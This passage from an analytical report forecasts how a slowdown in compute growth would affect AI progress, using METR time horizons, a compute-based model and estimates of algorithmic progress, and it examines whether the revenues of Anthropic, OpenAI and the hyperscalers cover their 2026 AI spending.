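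He also claims that developers "may have lost the ability to effectively turn more compute into more intelligence". This is easier to test, because it implies that models should improve little unless they use more reasoning. Some evidence suggests otherwise. GPT-6 Astra did almost as well on ARC-AGI-3 with its reasoning setting at "none", although it still took many turns and could build on what it had written. Epoch reports that models' ability to solve problems in a single pass through the network, without writing any steps, appears to be growing exponentially. It adds that RL doesn't seem to be the reason, which would leave pretraining or better data as the likely causes.

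No developer has published how much RL went into its leading 2026 models, so outsiders can't tell how much of Ord's hundredfold headroom is left. The tenfold increase in RL between o1 and o3 took only months and added less than a tenth to the cost of training. But once a developer's RL compute matches its pretraining compute, another tenfold increase in RL requires 5.5 times as much total training compute. The industry's new capacity has been growing 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the increase would take almost two years, and the next tenfold increase nearly two and a half.

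## How far capability would slow if compute growth slowed

Developers would need even longer for such tenfold increases if their supply of chips grew more slowly. In a model by Whitfill and colleagues, growth in METR's time horizon slows by the same proportion as growth in compute.

### From compute to time horizon

The horizon Y depends on effective compute, AC (algorithmic efficiency times training compute). If E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, then

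growth rate of A = constant × E^λ ÷ A^β

The exponent λ measures how much more experiments speed up discovery, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. If E stayed fixed, A would keep rising and its growth rate would keep falling. For algorithms to improve at a steady rate, E^λ has to grow as fast as A^β, so

growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of E

Let γ be the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises 1 percent. If developers divide their compute between training and experiments in stable proportions, then

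growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth rate of compute

These growth rates are logarithmic, so growing fourfold a year counts as twice as fast as growing twofold. If γ, λ and β stay constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

Nesov's growth rates provide an example. If compute growth fell from 3.55-fold to 1.4-fold a year, a horizon that now doubles every four months would double every

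4 months × ln 3.55 ÷ ln 1.4 ≈ 15 months

Going from 16-hour tasks to one-month tasks (about 170 working hours) would then take more than four years instead of 14 months. This is only an illustration, because Nesov's rates describe the largest systems for training a single model, while Whitfill and colleagues count all of a developer's research compute. The same calculation gives 11 months if it starts from 2.5-fold growth, the recent rate for the industry's new capacity.

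### The test on Llama and Qwen

If γ is constant and the algorithms stay the same, a plot of horizon against training compute should be a straight line on logarithmic axes. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ in size but were trained with nearly the same methods. They ran the Llama models directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally would, and inferred the Qwen models' horizons from benchmark scores.

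A single slope fitted all 30 data points well, with an R² of 0.906, where 1 would mean that each group of points lay exactly on a straight line and the lines were parallel. Ten times the compute multiplied the horizon by about 2.8. The trend flattened at the top, possibly because Meta trained all its Llama sizes on the same text, so the ratio of model size to text varied. When the researchers counted only the compute that a well-balanced model would have needed to reach the same loss, R² rose to 0.949.

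Some flattening remained, and a curve with declining returns fitted even better, at 0.972. With declining returns, a slowdown in compute growth delays AI's ability to do one-week tasks by seven years instead of two.

The test covers only two model families, both from 2024, before developers put much compute into reinforcement learning. It also can't show that better algorithms require more compute because, as the researchers acknowledge, the same straight line would fit any theory in which γ is constant.

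### The forecast under OpenAI's plans

Whitfill and colleagues estimated future compute from OpenAI's spending projections, which The Information reported in September 2025. Under those projections, compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI would reach 50 percent reliability on one-month tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 as the old trend implied. For 80 percent reliability, the delay would be seven years.

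Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown begins. If progress drops to a third of its former pace, a milestone that was one year away takes three years, a delay of two, while one that was three years away takes nine, a delay of six.

The forecast for 50 percent reliability already looks out of date. If the time horizon doubled every four months from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, it would reach one-month tasks by about the middle of 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown. The delay at 80 percent reliability is harder to dismiss, because that horizon is much shorter.

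OpenAI has also changed its plans. Fortune (2025) noted that the projections it reported in November predated the company's latest computing deals. In early 2026, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Compute Spend Could Hit $600 Billion by 2030* reported a compute target of about $600 billion, down from the $1.4 trillion of infrastructure commitments that Sam Altman had claimed. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reported that the company expected to spend $665 billion on training and running models through 2030, with nearly $440 billion of that going to training.

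How much this changes the forecast depends on when the extra money is spent. If the new plan spends twice as much as the old one in every year, compute growth slows on the same date and by the same amount as before. Since OpenAI's research compute and METR's horizon had grown at nearly the same rate, the horizon would be about twice as long throughout, and milestones after the slowdown would arrive one doubling time earlier, which is 15 months at the slow rate in the example above. If most of the extra spending comes in 2029 and 2030, the slowdown starts later or is milder. The reported totals don't show which case is closer to the truth.

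### How fast algorithms improve

The slowdown would be much milder if algorithms kept improving at their present pace regardless of compute. Estimates of that pace vary more than tenfold.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the most widely used estimate of algorithmic progress. It uses the Chinchilla formula, but lets effective data and effective model size grow exponentially with the calendar year. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss fell by a factor of about three each year between 2012 and 2023. The method assumes that all developers have equally good techniques at any given time. Whitfill has argued that dropping this assumption could make the estimated growth up to nine times slower.

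*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) measured capability instead of loss by combining 38 benchmarks into one scale. It used three Llama families to estimate how much capability rises with compute when the methods stay the same. It credited the frontier's remaining gains, about sixfold a year, to better algorithms and data. But the estimate was fourfold with one Llama family and twentyfold with another, and the paper could not explain the difference.

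The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year. It tracked the least compute that anyone had used to reach each level, so it measures how quickly developers learn to use less compute to repeat what others have done. Repeating a result is easier than advancing the frontier, partly because developers can distill larger models. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of a larger model's capability with 3 percent of the training compute, but somebody had to train the larger model first. The leading developer therefore couldn't necessarily keep advancing at the catch-up rate with a fixed supply of chips.

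Some estimates are guesses. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who worked on the threefold and sixfold estimates, now guesses tenfold. In Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt guesses 4.5-fold, because reinforcement learning and better data can improve a model's work without lowering its loss. Dario Amodei guessed about fourfold in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

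Experiments that retrain old designs give lower numbers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reconstructed a gain of 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) measured 1.57-fold a year from 2019 to 2025.

The last column of the table assumes that the horizon currently doubles every four months, that compute growth falls from 3.55-fold to 1.4-fold a year, and that algorithms keep improving at the listed rate.

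| Source | Gain a year | Range | Horizon doubling time after the slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57-fold | 1.49–1.65 | 8.7 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | not given | 7.5 months |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3-fold | 1.5–64 | 6.6 months |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | 1.9–37 | 6.3 months |
| Redwood Research | 4.5-fold | not given | 6.0 months |
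| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1–50 | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 2–50 | 5.4 months |
| MIRI | 20-fold | 2–200 | 5.1 months |

Across the disputed estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress, the doubling time varies only from about five to nine months. If algorithmic progress depends on compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, the doubling time is 15 months. Whether algorithms need growing compute therefore matters more for predicting a slowdown than exactly how fast they have been improving.

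Ho and colleagues estimate that if training compute stopped growing, better algorithms alone would raise capability by 0.3 points a year on their scale, compared with a recent trend of 0.55. By their conversion, the slower rate would double time horizons every seven or eight months. In the Whitfill model, by contrast, progress would keep slowing toward zero.

### Whether better algorithms need more compute

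Gundlach and colleagues trained small transformers and removed improvements that researchers had made since 2017. Most of these improvements had each reduced the compute needed by less than half. They also helped less in combination than their separate gains suggested. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from switching to transformers, gives a 21.7-fold improvement, but the team measured only 7.9-fold.

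The advantage of transformers over LSTMs, the older design they replaced, grew with scale. An LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023 gives a 352-fold gain in compute efficiency from the switch. Correcting Kaplan's advice on how to balance model size against the amount of training text added another 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88 percent of the progress that the team could reconstruct.

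Much of the progress that seems to come from a steady flow of new ideas may therefore come from two old ideas whose benefit grows with scale. A developer that stopped scaling would get no further gains from them, however good its researchers were. It might also overlook new ideas of the same kind, because they look unimpressive in small experiments.

The measured rate of efficiency improvement also depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger sparse transformers appears to gain 63 percent a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but shows no gain over time when compared with ordinary transformers, because its advantage over them stays at twofold.

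The analysis's main weakness is that it extrapolates from LSTM experiments that used fewer than 10^17 operations to about 10^22. It also ends in 2023, so it leaves out reasoning models. Compute can't easily explain all the progress since then. Epoch AI observes that capabilities rose over a recent year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the likelier cause.

Patel and Han tested the role of data by training small models on each combination of seven model designs and seven public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 operations, the newest text reduced the compute needed 12-fold and the newest design reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they reduced it about 15-fold, far less than the 44-fold reduction expected if the two gains multiplied. Patel and Han warn that large models may benefit less from careful selection of text. Selection can also improve a fixed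 stock of text only so much, and they caution that most of their collections are different selections from the same archive, Common Crawl.

Beren Millidge argues more broadly that most algorithmic progress has come from better data (*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, 2025). He credits even the recent success of reinforcement learning partly to data, because better data had made models good enough to earn some reward from the start. He also sees signs that new designs have begun to contribute more.

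If data is the main driver of progress, a shortage of chips would slow it less, but a shortage of money may slow it just as much. Greenblatt distinguishes writing a better data filter, which is ordinary research, from paying many people to build practice environments. Developers can accumulate these environments much as they do chips, but only while they can pay for them. OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data, according to Epoch AI.

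Growth in the number of researchers may also drive progress. Whitfill and colleagues tested a version of their model in which labor contributes two thirds of the input to new ideas and staff numbers grow 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's had. Halving compute growth then slowed the horizon's growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. The difference is small because staff grew too slowly to explain much of the past trend. With the same constants, if compute growth fell from 3.55-fold to 1.4-fold a year and hiring continued, the horizon would double about every 11 months. If AI that does research tripled the effective amount of research labor every year, the doubling time would instead be about seven months.

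The model also depends on the past trend having been steady, but METR's time horizon now doubles in about four months instead of seven, and Ho and colleagues find a similar acceleration in capability starting in April 2024. Unless compute growth sped up by the same proportion, the ratio of capability growth to compute growth, which is constant in the forecast, has changed.

How much a slowdown in compute growth would matter depends on why the trend sped up. If reinforcement learning made each chip more productive, all of the faster progress would slow with compute, giving the 15-month doubling time above. If the extra speed came from something that needs no additional chips, that part would continue. The horizon now doubles three times a year, up from 1.7. Slowing only the original 1.7 and keeping the extra 1.3 would leave about 1.7 doublings a year, or one every seven months. METR thinks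 AI assistance caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, which suggests the milder case, although the agents providing that assistance also need chips.

### The delay before progress slows

Whitfill and colleagues assume that the horizon responds to compute immediately, although they acknowledge that it can't. Their equation for algorithms contains a delay too. When compute stops growing, training runs stop getting larger, but researchers still have as many chips for experiments as before. Algorithms keep improving, and their rate of improvement falls only as ideas become harder to find. By the equation, it halves after

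1 ÷ (λ × past growth rate of experimental compute)

years. With past growth of 3.55-fold a year, or 1.27 on a natural logarithmic scale, this takes between nine and ten months if λ is 1, and about two years if λ is 0.4. The researchers use only the ratio of λ to β, so their forecast doesn't depend on which is right.

The table and the 15-month figure therefore describe different stages of the same slowdown. Just after compute growth falls, algorithms still improve at nearly their old rate, and the horizon doubles about every six months. The doubling time then lengthens toward 15 months as the lack of new experimental compute slows algorithmic progress.

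Greenblatt expects AI progress to slow long after compute growth does. In the comments on *Slowdown After 2028*, he guessed with low confidence that if companies stopped adding compute and staff, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve, because they would learn to make better use of what they had once they stopped constantly expanding. Developers also need time to set up very large training runs and find data for them, so they would still be learning to use their newest chips when growth slowed. If compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, he would expect obviously slower progress only around 2031 or 2032.

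A cut in spending also takes time to slow compute growth. If data centers already on order keep opening for two years, as Todd suggests, a cut in 2027 would slow compute growth in 2029 and might not clearly slow AI progress until 2031 or later. Other effects of a funding crisis would come sooner, because a company can stop hiring or buying practice environments within months. If that spending drives much of its progress, its models could start improving more slowly while its chip supply was still growing.

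A developer could also postpone the slowdown by moving chips from experiments to training its next model. If final training runs use a tenth of research compute, tripling that share would make the horizon about 1.6 times as long, by Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of γ. But this would leave 22 percent less compute for experiments, so later algorithms would improve more slowly.

Outsiders might struggle to recognize a change of pace when it happened. Ho and colleagues tested their detection method on simulated data in which progress suddenly doubled in speed, but not on slowdowns. With moderate noise, the method detected the change within two or three months, though it also reported an acceleration in 38 percent of simulations that had none.

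## Whether AI revenue is covering the spending

Until October 2026, the investors who pay for much of this compute had to judge the leading developers by leaked figures and run rates. On October 26 Anthropic published a prospectus, the document a company must issue before it sells shares to the public, and two weeks later reporters obtained OpenAI's third-quarter results. Anthropic's revenue now covers nearly all of its operating costs, while OpenAI's covers less than half. The hyperscalers remain very profitable, but three of the four largest are spending more cash than they bring in.

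### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's revenue rose 12-fold in 2025 to nearly $4.6 billion, but its operating expenses were $12.65 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). In the first half of 2026, it had revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of only $693 million, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports. It made its first operating profit, almost $1 billion, in the second quarter. In the third quarter, it had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, according to an amended filing covered in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

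Anthropic returned to a loss for two main reasons, according to the filing cited in CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). It spent $5 billion on short-term computing capacity, which costs far more than capacity under its multi-year contracts, and it recorded $2 billion in non-cash charges for a donation program. Without the donation charges, it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion.

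Anthropic spent 55 percent of its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, down from 201 percent a year earlier, according to The Indian Express's *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Subtracting first-half spending from the nine-month total gives $9.9 billion for the third quarter, or 58 percent of revenue. These figures include both training and inference, so Anthropic's revenue now also covers the compute used to develop future models.

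Anthropic's net loss for the nine months was much larger, at $104 billion, but $94 billion of it came from convertible notes and similar instruments rising in value as investors valued the company more highly. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. If a note converts into shares worth $1 billion and those shares triple in value, the company that owes the note must record a $2 billion loss, even though it has paid out no money.

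Growth is slowing, with revenue up 144 percent from the first quarter to the second and 47 percent from the second to the third. The latter rate would be 4.6-fold growth over a year, but Sacra (2026), a research firm, estimates that the run rate rose only from $65 billion in July to $80 billion in October, a pace of about 2.3-fold a year.

Anthropic's revenue must keep growing fast to cover the contracts it has signed. Its purchase and lease commitments total about $895 billion, nearly all for compute. About $70 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, and roughly another $378 billion, or $116 billion a year, by the end of 2030. If compute continues to take 58 percent of revenue, Anthropic will need about $200 billion a year from customers in that later period, three times its third-quarter rate. Revenue of $100 billion a year would not cover the compute bill.

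Many of these payments are due whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. They include at least $114.5 billion to Google through 2033 and $110 billion to Amazon through 2036. Dario Amodei said early in 2026 that a developer could go bankrupt if it planned for tenfold growth and got fivefold. In the third quarter, Anthropic seems to have planned for too little growth instead, since it had to rent extra capacity at high prices. It has time to correct an error because it held $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before it sold any shares to the public.

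### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI was much larger than Anthropic in 2025, with revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Those figures come from a leaked audited statement, according to capefearadvisors's *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had overtaken it. OpenAI's revenue that quarter was $10 billion, up about 50 percent from the second quarter, but PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that its operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. Including stock-based pay, the third-quarter loss was about $13.5 billion, according to Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026). That figure is fairer to compare with Anthropic's, which also includes stock-based pay.

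| Company and period | Revenue | Operating loss | Loss per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | $8.1 billion | $1.76 |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $0.6 billion | $0.03 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $20.9 billion | $1.60 |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10.0 billion | $13.5 billion | $1.35 |

Anthropic and OpenAI started 2026 with similar losses for their size, so heavy losses are not inevitable for a frontier developer. Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, many of which pay by the token. OpenAI has a huge consumer product in ChatGPT, but only about 100 million people, or 8.5 percent of its weekly users, pay for it. Advertising to the rest should eventually earn more, but so far it brings in only $3 billion a year.

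OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80 percent more than it had forecast, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). It expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027, when it forecasts that revenue will triple from $35 billion to about $105 billion. It had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, enough to cover the expected burn.

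But OpenAI's sales have stopped growing. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below its internal outlook, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources and reprinted by Hindustan Times. OpenAI's chief financial officer had confirmed the September figure. Axios, also citing unnamed sources, had put annual recurring revenue near $70 billion in late September. The gap between these estimates is a good reason to prefer booked revenue where it exists.

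OpenAI would have to end 2027 with revenue at an annual rate of about $190 billion to take in $105 billion that year, if it started at a rate of $50 billion and grew steadily. If revenue instead stayed at $50 billion and costs didn't change, OpenAI would burn about $95 billion that year, most of the money it has. Costs would fall somewhat, though, because serving fewer customers takes less inference. OpenAI has also committed to about $750 billion of compute by the end of the decade.

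The Journal's sources blame the stall largely on GPT-6.2, the model that scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Customers had responded well to GPT-6 in September and bought more. Two months of sales are too few to establish a trend, but a better score on a hard reasoning test didn't bring in more money by itself. That gap between measured capability and revenue matters as much to the funding question as the pace of research.

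### The hyperscalers' cash

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent $207 billion on AI-related capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $113 billion a year earlier. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) adds that they forecast another $232 billion for the fourth quarter and close to $750 billion for the year. Totals for 2026 vary with the date of the guidance and which companies are counted. After the first quarter, the same four planned to spend about $725 billion, and totals that include Oracle or specialist data center companies will be higher.

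When a company pays for chips and buildings, its cash falls by the full amount, but it deducts the cost from profit over the years it uses them. It can therefore report high profits while running short of cash. Alphabet's quarterly free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital expenditure, fell from $24.5 billion to minus $9.1 billion in a year. Its capital expenditure in the quarter was $51.4 billion, so its operations must have generated about $42 billion. Free cash flow was also negative at Amazon and Meta, but positive at Microsoft.

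Hyperscalers are raising outside money to help pay for AI. Alphabet has borrowed and plans to raise $85 billion by issuing shares, and Meta is looking to raise up to $95 billion. This weakens the argument that hyperscalers can fund AI from their older businesses whatever investors think. Those businesses earn enough to fund a lower level of spending, but not the present level.

Google's and Amazon's AI sales are growing fast. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103 percent in a year to $30.7 billion in the quarter, and Amazon Web Services grew 39 percent to $46 billion. Google says customers want more data center capacity than it can supply. But Google's search revenue growth slowed from 19 percent in the first quarter to 12 percent in the third, which Business Standard attributes to users reading Gemini's answers instead of following links. If AI is replacing some of Google's advertising income,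 the company's net gain from AI is smaller than its AI revenue.

### What one year of spending must earn

A rough calculation shows how much revenue would justify the $750 billion. Suppose the equipment lasts n years and investors want a return of r a year. If a share s of what customers pay for AI is left to pay for chips and buildings, then

annual revenue = capex × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n) ÷ s

To earn a 10 percent return on equipment that lasts four years, the owners must receive $237 billion a year after running costs. Suppose they rent the capacity to a developer that has a gross margin of 50 percent and whose only cost of serving customers is compute. Half of the developer's revenue then goes to the owners as rent. If the owners spend a fifth of that rent on electricity and staff, 40 cents of each dollar that customers pay is left for the equipment. Customers would therefore have to pay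 about $590 billion a year for four years.

PitchBook (2026) assumed gross margins of 40 to 50 percent when it valued Anthropic. The last column covers owners who sell computing services directly to customers and keep 80 percent of revenue after running costs.

| Equipment life | Through a developer with a 50% margin | Through a developer with a 40% margin | Sold directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $750 billion a year | $630 billion | $380 billion |
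| 4 years | $590 billion | $490 billion | $300 billion |
| 6 years | $430 billion | $360 billion | $220 billion |

Reasonable assumptions give estimates of the revenue needed to cover the spending that differ by more than a factor of three. A chip's useful life is especially hard to estimate because an old chip may still work but earn little once newer ones do the same job for less. A higher margin for the developer raises the required revenue because less of each dollar reaches the owner of the equipment.

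Anthropic and OpenAI together took in $27 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of $108 billion, which is half of the lowest figure in the table. But other companies also use these data centers, and much of the equipment bought in 2026 wasn't yet running. It may be fairer to compare last year's spending with this year's revenue growth. In the third quarter of 2025, the four companies were spending at an annual rate of $452 billion. Assuming a four-year equipment life and direct sales, covering that spending requires about $180 billion of new revenue. Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services have since added about $114 billion in annual revenue, not counting Microsoft's cloud business or any gain in Meta's advertising.

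By this measure, equipment already in use may come close to paying for itself, although some cloud growth is unrelated to AI. Current spending would need much more revenue to pay off. If capital expenditure reaches $1 trillion in 2027, as one analyst expects, covering 2026 and 2027 spending together would take about $1.4 trillion in revenue a year, assuming the equipment lasts four years and the developer has a 50 percent margin.

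### When suppliers pay their customers

Some of this cloud revenue comes from AI developers, which makes it easy to count the same money twice. A customer might pay $100 for Claude, and Anthropic might then pay Google $58 for compute. Adding the two companies' sales gives $158 of AI revenue, but only $100 came from someone using AI. The cloud companies also resell Claude and keep a fee on each sale. Their marketplaces brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. These partner fees rose by $2.7 billion in that half-year, so Anthropic's revenue is also well above what it keeps after paying them.

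A cloud provider's revenue can also come from its own investments. If Google invests $10 billion in Anthropic and Anthropic spends it on Google's chips, Google has $10 billion of cloud revenue, none of it from outside customers. Google also gets a larger stake in Anthropic, but the deal's value to Google depends on whether Anthropic later earns money from others.

Google has invested about $23 billion in Anthropic and promised $20 billion more if Anthropic meets performance targets. Amazon has invested about $18 billion and committed up to $15 billion more. Even if both pay in full, their investments would cover only about a third of the $225 billion Anthropic must pay them. Much of the rest is already coming from Anthropic's customers, who paid $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, compared with a compute bill of $19 billion.

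The worry about circular money applies more to OpenAI. In 2025, close to half of its $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, which owns part of the company. That was more than OpenAI's total revenue, so some of what Microsoft booked as sales must have come from investors.

Other arrangements keep spending out of the usual totals. In a deal called Big Sky, a company set up for the purpose borrowed $35 billion to buy chips and rent them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which makes the chips, guarantees most of the debt. It announced another deal worth $63 billion on the day of the prospectus. The loans are not Anthropic's, and the chips don't appear in the capital expenditure of Alphabet or Amazon. If Anthropic stopped paying rent, Broadcom would owe the lenders money just as it lost a major customer. The hyperscalers' total spending can therefore understate how much money is at risk, and adding up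 companies' revenue can exaggerate demand.

### Whether customers are getting a return

An AI supplier can grow for a while by selling to companies that are only experimenting, so it matters whether customers benefit. In US Census Bureau surveys, the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40 percent of companies with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent.

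*The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by MIT's Project NANDA, reported that 60 percent of organizations had evaluated a specialized AI tool, 20 percent had run a pilot and 5 percent had put one into use with a measurable effect. People who doubt AI's returns often cite this as evidence that 95 percent of organizations get no return from AI, but the 95 percent includes the 80 percent that never ran a pilot. Among organizations that did, one in four succeeded, which is an ordinary result for new business software. The report drew on 52 interviews, 153 survey responses and a review of some 300 public projects, a sample too small and informal to support a precise figure for the whole economy.

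McKinsey's unchanged 37 percent is better evidence of a problem, but it doesn't show whether firms that already gained from AI are now gaining more. Anthropic's accounts suggest that some are. For every $100 that customers spent a year earlier, the same group now spends about $900, even counting those who left or cut back. A company might buy AI for a year without knowing whether it helps, but it would be strange to increase its spending ninefold without knowing.

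Anthropic's revenue is also concentrated. Its five largest customers provide about a quarter of it, and around 250 customers spend at least $10 million a year. Sales have grown rapidly despite modest adoption partly because a small number of firms, many of them writing software, use AI very heavily. Suppliers will probably need much heavier use in other kinds of work to earn the sums in the table above. That revenue will be harder to earn if models remain best at tasks that a program can check, as the skeptics expect.

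### The selloff

Investors turned against AI spending in late October, just as the accounts were improving. On October 29, after reporting third-quarter results, the four hyperscalers lost $900 billion in market value. Alphabet fell 13 percent even though its cloud revenue had doubled. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that a week later the Nasdaq was down 5.2 percent by midday and Nvidia was down 8 percent. The immediate cause was the US midterm elections, in which voters backed limits on new data centers, so that day's fall partly reflected fears that companies would not be allowed to build them.

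Lenders became nervous too. On November 25, Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* reported a yield of almost 18 percent on bonds due in 2031 from CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing capacity. A bond's yield rises as its price falls, and is roughly the interest rate the company would have to pay to borrow more. To break even, a $10 billion data center that lasts four years must earn $3.2 billion a year after running costs if it is financed at 10 percent, or $3.7 billion at 18 percent. The higher rate would make some projects unprofitable even if demand did not fall.

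The same warning appeared in the market for credit default swaps, whose buyers pay a yearly premium and receive compensation if a borrower defaults. Premiums reached record levels for Oracle, Alphabet, SpaceX and CoreWeave. Alphabet's premium could rise a lot and still be small, so a record doesn't mean that investors expect it to default. CoreWeave's bond yield shows that investors have much more serious doubts about that company.

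Anthropic sold its shares at $83 and began trading on November 19, opening at $111.50. Five days later the shares fell below the offer price amid a wider decline in technology stocks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*. They reached a low of $73.85 the next day. By December 3 they had climbed to a record $122.18, which valued the company at about $1.63 trillion, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. Nothing in the company's accounts had changed over those two weeks, so neither price is much evidence of whether AI revenue is covering the spending.

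The record price shows how much growth shareholders expect. Before the filing, PitchBook calculated that a $965 billion valuation would require $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030. At the same ratio, a $1.63 trillion valuation would require roughly $580 billion to $760 billion, or seven to ten times Sacra's figure for the October run rate.

OpenAI has had a harder time raising money. It reduced the size and target valuation of its latest funding round and, according to Dina, is still trying to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It has no rating from the major credit agencies, so borrowing is expensive. Investors are therefore treating the two developers differently, which is consistent with concern about losses rather than a general retreat from AI.

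### From doubt to spending cuts

The hyperscalers were still raising their spending when the selloff began, and their guidance for the fourth quarter is 12 percent above the third. Even after the November 5 fall, the technology analyst Dan Ives expected the industry to spend well over $1 trillion in 2027. But he now expects growth in spending to peak that year instead of in 2028 or 2029. Compute would still increase each year after that, but at a slower rate.

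The hyperscalers gave that guidance in October, before the election and before lenders began charging more in November, so it can't show whether managers have since changed their minds. CoreWeave and other companies that depend on borrowing are likely to cut spending first. OpenAI would find it harder to avoid cuts than Anthropic, which has just raised money and covers most of its costs.

Demand for Nvidia's chips may also be weakening. In early December The Information reported unsold servers and falling rental rates. Lower rents would hurt data center owners but help developers such as Anthropic, which paid a high price for short-term capacity only months earlier. If rents keep falling, developers could get more compute for the same money for a while, but owners would lose their reason to build more data centers.

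## What forecasters expect and how the two questions combine

Falling chip rents and nervous lenders would do far more damage if there also turned out to be a limit on what language models can do. The table combines the two questions. Funding "holds" if spending keeps growing about as fast as it has since 2024. Language models "can reach AGI" if systems built on them reach it through more additions like RL, without developers replacing the core method.

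| | Funding holds | Funding doesn't hold |
|---|---|---|
| **LLMs can reach AGI** | Progress continues at the present pace or faster, and AGI could be a few years away | AGI arrives later, because developers have fewer new chips |
| **LLMs can't reach AGI** | Models improve at checkable work, then level off, and their revenue can pay for a replacement | Models level off, and the search for a replacement has to manage with much less money |

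Funding could fail to hold in this sense without a crash. *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026) cites projections that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will invest nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion a year from 2027 through 2030. If spending stays flat at $1 trillion a year, the computing power they buy each year would grow only as chips get cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year instead of the recent 2.5-fold. Under the Whitfill model, the doubling time of METR's time horizon would eventually rise from four months to 11 or more.

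If language models can't reach AGI but keep selling, their revenue might fund the research that replaces them. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came to $68 billion at an annual rate. One percent of that is about $680 million a year, nearly a quarter of the $3 billion that Sutskever's company had raised. If new ideas can be tested on a small scale first, that money would pay for many attempts, and Anthropic would already have the data centers to scale up whichever one worked.

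But a company with a popular coding agent will usually find it easier to justify another improvement to the agent. David Cahn worries that the boom crowds out other approaches because companies hire the doctoral students who might have pursued them. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) points out that the leading models are too large and expensive for universities to develop, and asks whether academics need much larger computing budgets. Investors have still backed dissenters such as Sutskever, so money is probably less scarce than people willing to spend years on an unfashionable idea.

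If both fail, the closest precedents are the "winters" that followed earlier periods of over-promising, when many machine learning researchers avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence", according to AAAI. This time, bankrupt data centers would rent out their chips cheaply, so academics could test ideas that they can't afford to test now. But scaling up a successful idea would be harder, because investors would have just lost a fortune on the previous one.

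### Why the two risks go together

A technical plateau would hurt revenue. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, estimated that the leading developer's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI):

growth in revenue = 10^(gain in ECI points ÷ 15)

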